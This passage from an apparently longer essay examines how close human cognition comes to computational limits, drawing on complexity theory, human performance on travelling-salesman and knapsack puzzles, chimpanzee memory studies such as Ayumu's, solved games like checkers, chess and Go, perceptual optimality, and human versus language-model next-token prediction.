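The first step is mistaken because a problem that is hard in the worst case can be much easier in typical cases. The shortest tour of Sweden is one counterexample, and researchers have solved travelling salesman problems exactly for as many as 85,900 places. Gwern also cites a program that solved a planning puzzle by turning it into a SAT formula with 926,857 variables and 11.3 million clauses. Trying every assignment would be infeasible at that size, but real formulas have structure that a good program can use. Genewein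 and colleagues likewise argue, in discussing superintelligence, that complexity limits are often worst-case bounds and that practical methods often do far better.

Some problems do seem to be hard in typical cases, though. Examples include breaking a good cipher and the planted clique problem, in which the graph is random rather than designed by an adversary to be difficult. Gwern argues that spies rarely need to break a code's mathematics, because they can steal the key or tamper with the computer. Mathematicians can't find a new proof this way, because nobody has written it yet.

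Gwern also argues that approximate answers are often good enough. By 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length, a difference that would hardly matter to a delivery company. But some problems are hard even to approximate well. In a 3SAT formula whose clauses each contain three different variables, assigning true and false at random satisfies seven-eighths of the clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above seven-eighths is NP-hard, even when some assignment satisfies every clause. Approximation also helps less in mathematics than in logistics, because one false step may invalidate a proof.

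Complexity classes also ignore constant factors, which can decide what anyone can compute in practice. Gwern notes that careful code and special chips can make the same algorithm run many times faster, and that an AI can use far more hardware than one brain. Constants can also make a theoretical advance useless in practice, as with the new 3SAT algorithms. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) worked with Claude models to calculate how large a formula must be before Anthropic's method has a better proved running time than older ones. Even after his improvements, the answer is about 2^420 clauses for formulas with as many variables as clauses, while the observable universe contains only roughly 2^266 atoms. The refutation therefore didn't make any working SAT program faster.

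Finally, a small advantage can decide a contest. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of 2882 with the 3358 of Komodo, a leading program in 2016. The standard formula gives Komodo an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−476/400)), or about 0.94 points per game. If we treat this as the chance of winning each game and ignore draws, Komodo would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time. Chess is too hard for either player to search to the end, but Komodo only has to choose slightly better moves throughout the game to win.

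Gwern concludes that we can learn little from complexity classes about what people or AI systems can do, except that neither is omnipotent. He is right that the theorems don't put the limit near human level, but they don't put it far away either. Even if the brain's rules of thumb were already the best available for its resources, worst cases would still differ from typical ones and small advantages would still win chess matches. AI's advantage would then come from hardware and copying, as Skalse expected.

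### How people do on hard problems

Psychologists have tested people on small versions of these problems. In *Human Performance on the Traveling Salesman Problem* (1996), James MacGregor and Tom Ormerod asked people to draw the shortest round trip through 10 or 20 points on a page. Twenty points allow about 6 × 10^16 tours, but people's tours were typically about 1% longer than the best known. Difficulty depended more on the number of points inside the outline formed by the outermost points than on the total number. This makes sense because the shortest tour never crosses itself and visits the outermost points in their order around the outline, which people can see.

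Matthew Dry and colleagues tested larger maps in 2006, with 10 to 120 points. At 120 points, people's tours were about 11% longer than the shortest possible, and the time they took grew roughly in proportion to the number of points. An exact method needs much more computation as maps grow, so people must have given up some accuracy to save time. Maps are also easier than the general problem. For points on a plane, the bounds that Brunner and colleagues list have an exponent that grows with about the square root of the number of points. Someone given a table of the 7,140 distances between 120 places, instead of a map, would also lose the visual help.

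People can rely less on their eyes in knapsack problems, where they have to choose items with the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit. In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems* (2016), Carsten Murawski and Peter Bossaerts gave 20 volunteers eight such puzzles with 10 to 12 items each. They measured difficulty by how many items a solver has to choose deliberately before they can complete the best solution by always taking the remaining item with the most value per unit of weight. People found the best solution less often as this number rose. Only a minority found it, and they seemed not to realise they had. Judged by the value they packed, however, people did better on the harder puzzles, so missing the best solution didn't necessarily mean losing much value.

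Juan Pablo Franco and colleagues then looked for a measure of hardness that works across tasks. *Task-Independent Metrics of Computational Hardness Predict Human Cognitive Performance* (2022) used yes-or-no versions of the knapsack, travelling salesman and satisfiability problems. Satisfiability puzzles with few clauses usually have many solutions, and those with very many clauses usually contain an obvious contradiction. The hardest puzzles lie in between, where a random puzzle is about as likely to have a solution as not. For large 3SAT formulas, this happens at about 4.3 clauses per variable. In all three tasks, people spent more effort on puzzles in the hard region and were less accurate.

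These results show that hardness affects people much as it affects programs, but they don't show how good people's methods are. A 12-item knapsack has only 4,096 possible selections, and a computer can check them all in well under a thousandth of a second. People struggled with puzzles this small because they could examine so few selections in the time they had. Under that limit, a solver's accuracy would fall with hardness whether it used the best possible method or wasted nine-tenths of its time.

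How well people compare with another method depends on how we measure effort. A person drawing a 120-point tour does very well for the number of deliberate choices involved. Always moving to the nearest unvisited point also takes about 120 choices, but it typically gives a tour around 25% longer than the shortest possible. The same person does badly if we count basic operations instead. A simple program that keeps replacing pairs of links whenever this shortens the tour gets within about 5% of the optimum on random maps, using perhaps 10^7 operations for 120 points. By Carlsmith's estimate, a brain performs about 10^17 operations in two minutes. Even if only a thousandth of them went into the tour, that would be ten million times as many as the program needs for a better result.

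## What comparisons with animals show

Many forecasts of very capable AI begin by comparing people with other animals. People build computers and send spacecraft to other planets, and no other species does anything similar, so intelligence seems to vary over a wide range. It would be a strange coincidence if people were at the top of that range. There is also no obvious reason for progress in AI to slow at the human level, so AI should soon become far more capable than people.

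Skalse set out this argument in *How Smart Are Humans?* in order to question its first step. Much depends on that step. A chimpanzee's brain consists of the same kinds of cells as a person's and is about a third of the size, so the gap in ability is, as we saw earlier, the usual evidence that better methods could achieve far more. (The argument that people are probably near the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation is a separate one, and rests on timing.)

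### Language and the human lead

Skalse instead suggests that humans have an innate ability to use complex language, which all other species lack, but are otherwise perhaps only 1.5 times as intelligent as other primates. On this view, spaceflight depends more on knowledge that people have passed on for thousands of years than on the reasoning of anyone alive. Humans without language couldn't reach space either, and nobody knows whether orangutans with language would eventually do so. A species can acquire language only once, so forecasters shouldn't count on a second gain of the same size.

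Children who grew up without language might show how much it contributes, but there are few cases and the evidence from them is poor. Skalse first thought that "feral" children were not obviously better than animals at solving problems. A commenter replied that the only well-documented cases may have involved developmental disabilities. Skalse then described Genie, who spent her first 13 years in isolation and at 14 had a mental age of between five and eight. She had also suffered severe abuse, so he drew no firm conclusion from her case. His argument depends only on the weaker premise that language is a great advantage to any species that has it.

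Cantlon and Piantadosi's *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* describes a project that taught a child and a bonobo, from the age of three months, to use a keyboard of symbols and to understand speech. During nine months of testing, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 morphemes, the smallest units of meaning, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. The bonobo understood much more than it produced, and could tell a request to put water in the coke from a request to put coke in the water. But it had trouble with long sentences and with requests that named two things, such as peas and sweet potatoes.

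The result from one bonobo suggests, but doesn't prove, that apes lack more than a good teacher. Another commenter in Skalse's discussion asked whether a monkey could learn calculus if it could communicate perfectly but was otherwise unchanged. If it couldn't, then whatever the monkey lacks may also be what makes human language possible. In that case, language is partly a result of greater intelligence, and we can't isolate what intelligence contributes to the human advantage simply by excluding the contribution of language.

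Tests of young children give some support to both sides. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022) reviews a comparison of 105 German toddlers, aged about two and a half, with 106 chimpanzees averaging ten years old. The toddlers did better on tests of social understanding but no better on tests of physical understanding. One would expect this if people start with similar physical reasoning to apes and a much stronger tendency to learn from each other. In a later study of two- to four-year-olds, though, children and apes started at the same level on the physical tests, and then the children pulled ahead while the apes hardly improved. Over those two years the children's brains had grown and they had been talking to adults, so the study can't show which mattered more.

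Vinding's *Chimps, Humans, and AI* makes the strongest claim that the gain cannot be repeated. He describes language and cumulative technology as steps from zero to one, which a species can take only once. After going from no physics to some physics, for example, it can only refine what it knows. He also points out that most of the change came long after human ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Early humans could presumably have learned modern mathematics, but they had no one to teach them.

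Vinding's second point is persuasive, so comparing a modern physicist with a chimpanzee greatly overstates the difference between their brains. His first point rules out less than it seems to, because later steps can still be large even if the first was unique. European mathematicians in 1600 already had language, writing and printed books, but they had not yet developed calculus.

Skalse's account of the human lead also supports an argument against him. If people got ahead by sharing knowledge, AI systems should get much further ahead, because they can share it far better. Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019 that speech carries about 39 bits of information per second, whatever the language. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite an estimate that a person's memory holds about a billion bits. Reciting that much at the speed of speech would take nearly 300 days without a break, and the listener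 would forget most of it, whereas a fast network connection can copy it in about a second.

Copying alone adds no knowledge, since the copies have all learned the same things. The commenter who made this reply therefore put more weight on merging, in which two systems that have learned different things combine into one. Engineers can already do a crude version of this. Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues showed in 2022 that averaging the connection strengths of several networks trained from the same starting point often gives a more accurate network than the best of them. That is still far from combining a chemist's knowledge with a programmer's. But the reply doesn't depend on AI reasoning any better than people do, so it gives no evidence about how much reasoning itself could improve.

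### Ayumu and the nine students

Skalse also doubted that people beat animals at everything, giving the example that "chimps have a much better short-term memory than humans". Vinding's essay makes a similar claim about working memory. The evidence for both claims comes mainly from Ayumu, a chimpanzee who lived at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute.

In 2004 the institute began teaching three chimpanzee mothers and their young to touch the numerals 1 to 9 on a screen in order. Ayumu's mother, Ai, already knew numerals. About a year later, the researchers began covering the remaining numerals with white squares as soon as the chimpanzee touched the first one. All six chimpanzees learned to touch the squares in the right order from memory. The three young ones generally did better than their mothers and responded faster than people did.

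*Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* describes a now-famous comparison in which Inoue and Matsuzawa showed five numerals for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds, then covered them all with squares. The shortest time is about how long a person takes to start moving their eyes, so it allows only one look. Touching the squares at random would give the right order once in 120 attempts.

Inoue and Matsuzawa tested a young chimpanzee, Ayumu, an adult chimpanzee, Ai, and nine university students. With exposures of 650 milliseconds, the students were right about 80% of the time and Ayumu did about as well, according to Society for Science's *Primate memory showdown*. At 210 milliseconds, the students fell to about 38%, while Ayumu stayed at about 79%. Ai, the best of the mothers, did worse than the average student, and her accuracy fell as the students' did when the exposures got shorter.

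Matsuzawa was confident that the difference was real. Live Science's *Chimps Have Better Short-term Memory Than Humans* quotes him telling an audience of scientists and journalists, "It's impossible for you," as he showed them a video of the task. Other researchers were more cautious from the start. Brannon, a psychologist who studies number skills in other primates, suggested in Science News' *Chimp Champ* that Ayumu might simply be an exceptional chimpanzee.

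A more basic fault in the comparison was that the chimpanzees had far more practice than the students. Each student took a single session of 50 trials. The chimpanzees took ten sessions, after practising the earlier version of the task for a year. Cantlon and Piantadosi put that practice at four sessions a week of 50 trials each, or around 10,000 trials. Inoue and Matsuzawa noted that Ayumu did well from his first session with timed exposures, but this is weak evidence that practice didn't matter, because the timed task was new to him only in how long the numerals stayed visible.

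In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) reported that two people matched the accuracy of the chimpanzee Ayumu after practicing the task. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson then trained two university students until they clearly beat him, with 90% accuracy to his 80%, according to Read and colleagues. In *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, Collins corrected his earlier post declaring the chimpanzee the winner, and quoted Cook and Wilson's complaint that people kept repeating the original claim uncritically.

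In *The Chimp Challenge*, Roberts and Quillinan (2014) put a version of the task online. The people who played it did better than the 2007 students had, but not as well as the chimpanzees. Matsuzawa had suggested that people are slower because they can't help attaching meanings to numerals, but Roberts and Quillinan found no support for this. Their result doesn't contradict the training studies if, as seems likely, most online players had much less practice than Ayumu.

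The evidence does not support the claim that chimpanzees have better short-term memory than people. The chimpanzee Ayumu did better than unpractised students at remembering what he had seen for a fifth of a second, but practised people can equal or beat him. The training studies involved only four people, which is too few to show how well an average person would do after 10,000 trials but enough to show that matching him is not impossible. Results from one outstanding chimpanzee also can't establish an advantage for the species. It is still unknown whether young chimpanzees need less practice than people to learn the task.

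### Searching boxes and cracking nuts

Ayumu's task mainly tests short-term memory, because the numerals don't change after the squares cover them. In 2019, Christoph Völter and colleagues tested working memory in 13 zoo chimpanzees with a search task that required them to keep updating what they remembered. As Völter explains in The Conversation, the chimpanzees watched someone hide food in several small boxes, then pointed to one box at a time. They got the food from each box they chose, and the empty box went back among the others. A screen hid the boxes for 15 seconds between choices, so the chimpanzees had to remember which ones they had already emptied.

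The best chimpanzees remembered at least four boxes, and Völter says that one young animal remembered more than seven. He concluded that chimpanzees perform about as well as seven-year-old children. Read and colleagues objected that he had compared the best chimpanzees with average children. They estimated how the wider group of chimpanzees would have done with six boxes:

| Full boxes chosen before the first empty one, out of six | Shuffled boxes that look different | Different-looking boxes that stay in place |
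|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Average seven-year-old | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| Chimpanzees that reached the six-box level | 5.67 (one animal) | 5.62 (six animals) |
| Read and colleagues' estimate for the wider group | 3.36 | 5.50 |

(The random figures follow from the rules of the task. The 3.36 leaves out the one animal that reached six boxes with shuffling.)

When the boxes moved around, the typical chimpanzee did only a little better than chance and worse than a seven-year-old. When the boxes stayed in place, everyone scored so close to the maximum of six that the test could hardly distinguish between them. Read and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees perform at the level of children aged about three and a half. The second column fits that conclusion less well than the first, though they point out that their estimation method favours the chimpanzees. One chimpanzee did very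 well in both conditions, which is a reason not to treat chimpanzees as interchangeable.

Völter notes that people usually search from one side to the other, or always take the boxes in the same order, so they only have to remember their last choice. Even the best chimpanzees never found such a strategy. With six boxes, a person with a good method needs to remember one item, while a chimpanzee without one needs to remember up to five. Because a better method can replace memory, a raw score on the task is a poor guide to memory capacity in either species.

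Read and colleagues put the working memory of chimpanzees at 2 ± 1 items, compared with the psychologist George Miller's 7 ± 2 for people. Much of their evidence comes from nut cracking. At Bossou in Guinea, chimpanzees crack a nut by putting it on a stone anvil and hitting it with another stone. About a quarter of them never learn to do this, despite watching others every day. Some of these put the nut on the anvil but hit it with a fist, and others hit it with a stone but leave it on the ground. Read and colleagues infer that these animals can hold two of the three objects in mind but not all three. In the Taï forest in Côte d'Ivoire, where tree roots serve as anvils and never move, all the chimpanzees learn.

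The inference is indirect, because an animal can fail to learn a skill for many reasons. For instance, none of 13 chimpanzees in one zoo learned to crack nuts, but Read and colleagues point out that they were older adults, past the age at which chimpanzees learn the skill. Card games test memory more directly. In *A Species Difference in Visuospatial Working Memory*, Washburn, Gulledge and colleagues had people and apes play a computer version of the children's game in which players turn over cards to find matching pairs. As Read and colleagues report the results, chimpanzees did slightly better than chance with two or three pairs of abstract images and no better than chance with four. People's advantage over chance grew as the number of pairs increased.

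The real gap is probably smaller than the one between 2 and 7. Miller's figure includes the benefit of tricks such as grouping items together and repeating them silently. Nelson Cowan, another psychologist, estimates that people can keep only about four items in the focus of attention at once. Ayumu also seems to remember more than two items. If he had remembered three of the five positions and guessed the order of the last two, he would have been right half the time. To reach 79%, he must have remembered a fourth position on more than half of his trials. Read and colleagues answer that a brief mental image of the screen isn't working memory. They may be right, but then Ayumu's performance is not evidence for or against their figure.

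### Competitive games

Chimpanzees have seemed to do better than people in some competitive games as well as in memory tests. In 2014, Christopher Martin, Colin Camerer, Matsuzawa and colleagues reported in *Scientific Reports* that six chimpanzees in Kyoto had followed game theory's prescriptions for simple competitive games more closely than two groups of people had, one in Japan and one in Guinea.

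In games of this kind, two players each choose left or right without seeing the other's choice. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose the matcher earns 3 for a match on the left and 1 for a match on the right, while the other player earns 2 for any mismatch. If the other player chooses left a quarter of the time, the matcher earns 0.75 on average from either side (3 × 1/4 on the left, 1 × 3/4 on the right). If the matcher chooses each side half the time, the other player also earns the same on average from either side. When both play this way, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The matcher's larger reward on the left should therefore change only the opponent's behaviour, but people tend to be drawn to the side with the larger reward, which moves them away from the equilibrium.

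Martin and colleagues found that the chimpanzees' choices came very close to the predicted frequencies and shifted when the rewards changed. The people played under similar conditions in that they didn't know their opponents' rewards at first and couldn't talk to each other. But the chimpanzees had years of experience with laboratory touchscreens, and each played against its own mother or child.

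Even if the difference is real, it is weak evidence about any kind of reasoning that mathematics needs. A player facing an opponent at equilibrium earns the same from every choice, so staying close to equilibrium brings no extra reward. Against an opponent with a habit, a player usually does best by leaving the equilibrium to exploit the habit. Closeness to equilibrium therefore measures how hard a player is to exploit, not how much the player wins. Players of two-choice games can also reach the equilibrium frequencies over the long run by always choosing the best reply to what the opponent has done so far, which takes some counting but no insight into the opponent's mind. The experiment is still good evidence that chimpanzees adjust quickly to a rival.

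### More capacity or better methods

According to most theories, a single ability, such as grammar or understanding other minds, makes people special. Cantlon and Piantadosi argued in 2024 that people have greater general information capacity, which they define as the amount of information a mind can store and pass between its parts per unit of time. If they are right, animals should show weak versions of abilities thought to be uniquely human, and people should outperform animals even on simple tasks that involve no language or social skill.

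People do much better than other animals on some simple tasks. In one, the learner must find food under the odd one out of three wooden objects. Chimpanzees needed 2,208 trials to reach 90% accuracy and monkeys needed 3,508, while cats and raccoons were still at chance after 4,800. Children aged three to five needed 203 on average, and six-year-olds needed 96. In another task, which tests how long the memory of an item lasts, monkeys forgot about three times faster than people, and pigeons about three times faster than monkeys. Children know what a test is and have usually played similar games, so the figures probably exaggerate the difference in underlying capacity. Cantlon and Piantadosi themselves think instruction accounts for some of the difference in performance.

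They also explain how a small increase in capacity could produce a new kind of ability. A learner who can hold only three items sees ABA and cannot tell that AB is repeating, which becomes visible only at ABAB. In their computer model, the shortest program for a sequence of fewer than four or five items was generally no shorter than the sequence itself, so even an ideal learner with such a small memory could only memorise what it saw. With a little more memory, the same learner could begin to discover rules without changing its method.

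People have limits of the same kind. Cantlon and Piantadosi give the sentence "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed", which is grammatical but which most readers can't follow. (The mouse saw the chef, the chef attacked the senator, and the senator laughed.) A simple computer program can untangle sentences nested ten deep, and so can a patient person with a pencil, so the limit here is people's working memory rather than their ability to understand.

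This account both supports and weakens Skalse's argument. It weakens it because a mind with more capacity than ours might gain further abilities, just as human brains did when their capacity grew. Language would then be one product of a change that could happen again. But nobody knows how large the next gain would be. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite a theorem that computers with more memory, relative to the size of the input, can solve problems that others can't. The theorem describes what happens as inputs grow without limit, so it doesn't show whether a mind that holds eight items would surpass one that holds four by as much as people surpass chimpanzees.

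Brain capacity is a computational resource. If people outperform other animals because their brains have more neurons running much the same algorithms, their lead shows what extra resources can achieve. It gives no reason to expect a large improvement from better methods with the same resources, which is what a self-improving AI on fixed hardware would need. People often cite the human lead over animals as evidence of better methods without checking whether humans and animals had equal resources, which they did not.

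Birds are harder to reconcile with the view that brains are near-optimal. Cantlon and Piantadosi note that crows and their relatives perform about as well as monkeys and apes on many tasks, and attribute this to their densely packed neurons. A raven's brain weighs about 15 grams and a chimpanzee's about 400. Kaya von Eugen and colleagues found in 2022 that neurons in awake pigeons use about a third as much glucose as those of mammals. A chimpanzee's brain does many things that these tests don't measure, so the difference in weight doesn't make it 25 times less efficient. Still, birds seem to have evolved a kind of brain, not found in mammals, that can do these tasks with less weight and energy.

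### What a chimpanzee advantage would prove

Skalse mentioned chimpanzees' supposedly better short-term memory to argue that the gap between people and animals is narrower than it seems. If chimpanzees did have better short-term memory, that would weaken the idea that people are smarter across the board, and with it the common argument that intelligence has a wide range. But it would also count against his suggestion that the human brain is near the best possible, because a brain a third of the size would be better at holding items in mind.

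Matsuzawa has proposed that human ancestors gave up this kind of memory as they acquired language. Skalse could reply that a brain that made such a trade may still be Pareto-optimal, because it lost one ability to gain another. To refute him, someone would have to find an animal that beats people at one mental task, matches them at all the others, and uses no more energy. No animal comes close to that, but this isn't strong evidence for his claim, since animals are a small and closely related sample of possible minds.

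Now that practised people have caught up with Ayumu, the comparison again puts people above chimpanzees, but it doesn't show how far people are from what is computationally possible. For short-term memory, we can estimate that distance without using animals. Seven random digits contain about 23 bits of information, while a brain has roughly 10^14 synapses and a cheap memory chip stores billions of bits. It therefore seems very unlikely that physics prevents a brain from holding an eighth digit.

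No similar estimate is available for mathematics. Skalse pointed out that researchers can't get animals to study mathematics, so it's unclear what the animals could do if they tried. No other species has proved a theorem, and comparing people with animals that prove none doesn't show how close people are to the best possible performance. Memory tests don't show this either, because mathematicians already have unlimited storage on paper. Someone who could hold 70 items in mind would spend less time looking back at the page, and might notice a link between two results that nobody else had considered together. How many more theorems that would produce depends on how often mathematicians are held up by not seeing such links, which the chimpanzee memory tests don't measure.

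## How close people come when the best answer is known

For some tasks, we know the best possible result, or at least a limit on it, from mathematics or computation, so we can compare people's performance with it directly.

If someone has proved the optimum, and the stated budget is large enough to reach it, the headroom is exactly the gap between the optimum and the human result. A proof that no result can pass a certain value sets an upper limit on the headroom for any budget. If we know only that a machine beats people, the headroom on the machine's budget is at least as large as its lead and could be much larger. For Helsgaun's tour of Sweden, researchers first proved an upper limit on the headroom and later proved that the headroom was zero.

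### Checkers

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) announced in *Checkers Is Solved* that a game without mistakes ends in a draw. Their project had begun in 1989. They worked backwards from the final positions to compute the correct result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. They also searched forwards from the start, following each line of play until it reached one of those positions. To prove a draw, a program needs only one adequate reply to each move the opponent might make, so they had to search only about 10^14 positions. Their program can always draw from the start of the game, but they didn't work out the result of every position with more than ten pieces.

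Grandmasters had believed for decades that checkers was a draw. The team that proved it used the best line of play from the human literature to guide the search. When they compared human analysis with the main lines of the proof, they found only unimportant errors in the analysis.

The best checkers player, Marion Tinsley, lost three games between 1950 and 1991, according to Schaeffer and colleagues. Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers* describes these as tournament losses. ChessBase's *500 billion billion moves later, computers solve checkers* gives seven losses in 45 years across many tens of thousands of games, including matches and exhibitions. If he played 30,000 games, seven losses is about one in 4,300.

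That record exaggerates how well he played, because a mistake costs a game only if the opponent takes advantage of it. Tinsley's opponents often aimed for dull draws. When he played Schaeffer's program Chinook in 1992, he won four games, lost two and drew 33, so in 39 games he lost almost as often as he had in four decades of tournaments. (Chinook was also far from perfect at the time, since it lost four.)

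Checkers experts as a group also made some long-lasting mistakes. Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* shows a position that masters considered a certain win for White for 97 years, until Chinook refuted that judgment in less than a second. Still, the best human player could hardly have improved his results. He could have turned a handful of losses into draws, and perhaps some draws into wins when his opponents made mistakes.

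### Chess

Computers have worked out the correct result of every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, counting the kings, though nobody has solved the full game. The first complete set of seven-piece tables dates from 2012, and the longest forced win in it takes 549 moves.

These tables let researchers test grandmasters against perfect play. In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Ken Thompson computed the table for king and queen against king and rook, which textbooks treated as a routine win for the queen. He challenged the American grandmaster Walter Browne to beat the table from a position that can be won in 31 moves with perfect play. Chess rules allow a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and Browne failed to win in time. After studying the ending, he tried again and captured the rook on the 50th move. Thompson later showed that two bishops usually beat a knight,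 although experts had thought since 1851 that the knight could hold a draw from a certain defensive position.

In 2016 Ashton Anderson, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan used such tables to find mistakes in many real games. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They measured a position's difficulty mainly by the proportion of legal moves that would be blunders. Difficulty predicted blunders much better than the player's rating or the time left on the clock. In a few kinds of position, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones.

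Some people who forecast AI have claimed that the best chess players are nearer to perfect play than to the median player, and one estimate based on ratings supports this. In 2011, Kenneth Regan and colleagues compared players' ratings with how much value their moves lost, measured in pawns by a chess program. The relationship was close to a straight line that reached zero loss at a rating of about 3,570. On that line, Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2,882 corresponds to losing about 0.04 pawns per move, and 1,700, a fairly typical rating for a tournament player, corresponds to about 0.12. Carlsen would then be about 700 points below perfect play and 1,200 above the typical tournament player. Jacobs's *How good are humans at mathematics?* takes the opposite view and calls the difference between a grandmaster and a computer "enormous", but gives no figures.

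The weak point is the estimate of 3,570 for perfect play. Regan and colleagues measured errors against an imperfect program, so the true figure could be higher. Leading programs now have ratings above 3,600 on lists compiled from games between programs, but those lists aren't calibrated to human ratings, so they don't refute the estimate. The claim holds as long as perfect play would rate below about 4,060. That seems likely, because most games between the strongest programs are draws. If chess is a draw with perfect play, as most experts believe, even a perfect player can't beat an opponent who makes no decisive mistake.

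Jacobs is also right in a sense, because the small losses from imperfect moves add up over a game. A top player can play close to perfectly and still lose to a program almost every time, as Carlsen's poor odds against Komodo showed earlier. In January 2016 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura played four games against Komodo in which the program started with a handicap, such as a missing pawn, and he still lost by 2½ to 1½.

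The history of chess programs also suggests that human ability varies widely. Slate Star Codex cites research by Katja Grace showing that programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. If all players had been about equally far from perfect play, programs would have passed them all at nearly the same time.

### Go

In Go, a weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, and the number needed for an even game is a good measure of the difference in skill. In 1997 the best Go program won a prize by beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone handicap, Slate Star Codex reports. At that time, the only estimates of how far people were from perfect play were their own. Professionals traditionally guessed that they would need about three stones against a perfect opponent.

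In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. A later version, Master, won all 60 of its online games against top players around the following New Year. Ke Jie, the highest-rated player in the world, then said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". In January 2018 Tencent's program Fine Art gave Ke Jie a two-stone handicap and won.

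The handicap results suggest a less bleak view than Ke Jie's. If the best programs can give top professionals about two stones, the old guess of three may be roughly right. Many amateurs would need nine stones or more against a professional, so top players are again closer to the best known play than to the typical player.

Nobody knows how far the best Go programs are from perfect play. Master had beaten every human it faced, but within a year it lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. Strong programs also have weaknesses that people can exploit. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a leading program, KataGo, by slowly surrounding its groups of stones, a threat it failed to detect. Researchers had found the weakness by using another program, but Pelrine had no help during the games.

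People fell short partly because they lacked knowledge that they could easily have used. Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. Judged by a modern Go program, the quality of the players' decisions changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo. Professionals started playing openings that their teachers had discouraged, such as placing a stone deep in a corner very early in the game. Their brains had not changed, so they could have made some of these gains earlier. Generations of full-time players with strong incentives and quick feedback had missed them because they learned from each other and made the same mistakes.

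### Perception and everyday judgement

Researchers measure how well people use their senses by comparing them with an ideal observer, a calculation that makes the best possible decision from the noisy information available. Its performance is an information-theoretic limit for any mind with the same information.

In 2002, Marc Ernst and Martin Banks reported the best-known example of near-optimal human judgment. Participants judged the height of a ridge that they could see, touch, or both. If visual estimates have a typical error of σ_v and touch estimates have a typical error of σ_t, the best way to combine them is a weighted average in which each weight is proportional to 1/σ². The error of the combined estimate is σ_vσ_t / √(σ_v² + σ_t²). For example, if vision has an error of 1 millimetre and touch 2 millimetres, vision should get 80% of the weight and the combined error should be about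 0.9 millimetres. Ernst and Banks made the image noisier in steps, and each time participants relied more on touch by about the right amount. Their combined estimates were also about as precise as the formula predicts.

This result concerns only how well people combine the two senses, because Ernst and Banks took σ_v and σ_t from each participant's own performance with one sense at a time. If the brain wastes half the information from the eyes, σ_v already includes that loss, and the participant can still match the ideal. Experiments that calculate the ideal from the image itself are a tougher test. In 1978 Horace Barlow had people judge whether part of a random pattern of dots was denser than the rest. At best, they did as well as an ideal observer would with about half as many dots.

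Practice doesn't guarantee efficiency either. Denis Pelli and colleagues reported in 2003 that people need much more contrast than an ideal observer to read words in visual noise, even very common words. Efficiency fell in proportion to word length, as if people had to identify each letter separately instead of recognising the whole word.

Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison reviewed the evidence against optimal perception in *Suboptimality in Perceptual Decision Making* (2018). They described eight kinds of suboptimal decision. For instance, people adjust too little when one answer is correct much more often than the other, misjudge how confident they should be, and balance speed and accuracy poorly. In some experiments they also give the wrong weights to different cues, contrary to what Ernst and Banks found. Rahnev and Denison recommended that researchers stop asking whether perception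 is optimal and instead build detailed models of what people do. Their review is also a reason not to treat one well-chosen success as typical.

In 2006 Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people to make everyday predictions, such as how long a man who is now 61 will live, or how much a film will earn in total if it has already taken a certain amount. They calculated the best predictions from real statistics, and the median answers were mostly very close to them. But Michael Mozer and colleagues showed in 2008 that a crowd would give much the same medians even if each person remembered only a couple of relevant examples. As in the forecasting tournaments, a group's combined answer can be near-optimal even when the individual answers are not.

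### Guessing the next word

Language models learn by predicting the next token in a text, and people also predict words whenever they read or listen. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) tested how well people predict tokens. In their game, 60 people worked through passages from the web, guessing each token and seeing the right answer before moving on to the next. They made 18,530 guesses in total.

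The players were right 29% of the time on average, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same dataset. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which has about a thousandth as many parameters as GPT-3, beat every player. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%, so practice made little difference in that time.

The test was somewhat unfair to people, because the players had not studied how the models split text into tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap between people and the models shrank considerably. They also tried to measure how well people assign probabilities, rather than just pick one token. People can't give a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, so 54 participants saw two candidates and rated how likely each was to be the real next token. The participants did worse than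 GPT-2-small, a model from 2019, but they could choose from only 11 levels of confidence, and some found the scoring confusing.

Knowing more facts also helps with predicting web text. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) notes that models may outperform people because they can hold more general knowledge, and that good predictors could still be poor planners. GPT-Neo-125M trained on around 300 billion tokens, 30 times Cannell's estimate of what a person takes in over a lifetime. People might do better than the model if both had read the same amount.

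GPT-Neo-125M uses about 250 million multiplications and additions per token, while Carlsmith estimates that a brain performs 10^15 operations per second. A player who thinks for one second therefore has about four million times as much computation as the model, yet makes worse guesses. So people have a lot of room to improve on this task once the data are in memory. But people did not evolve to predict exact next tokens. A speaker needs only one good way to continue a sentence, while predicting the next token requires weighing every way somebody else might have continued it.

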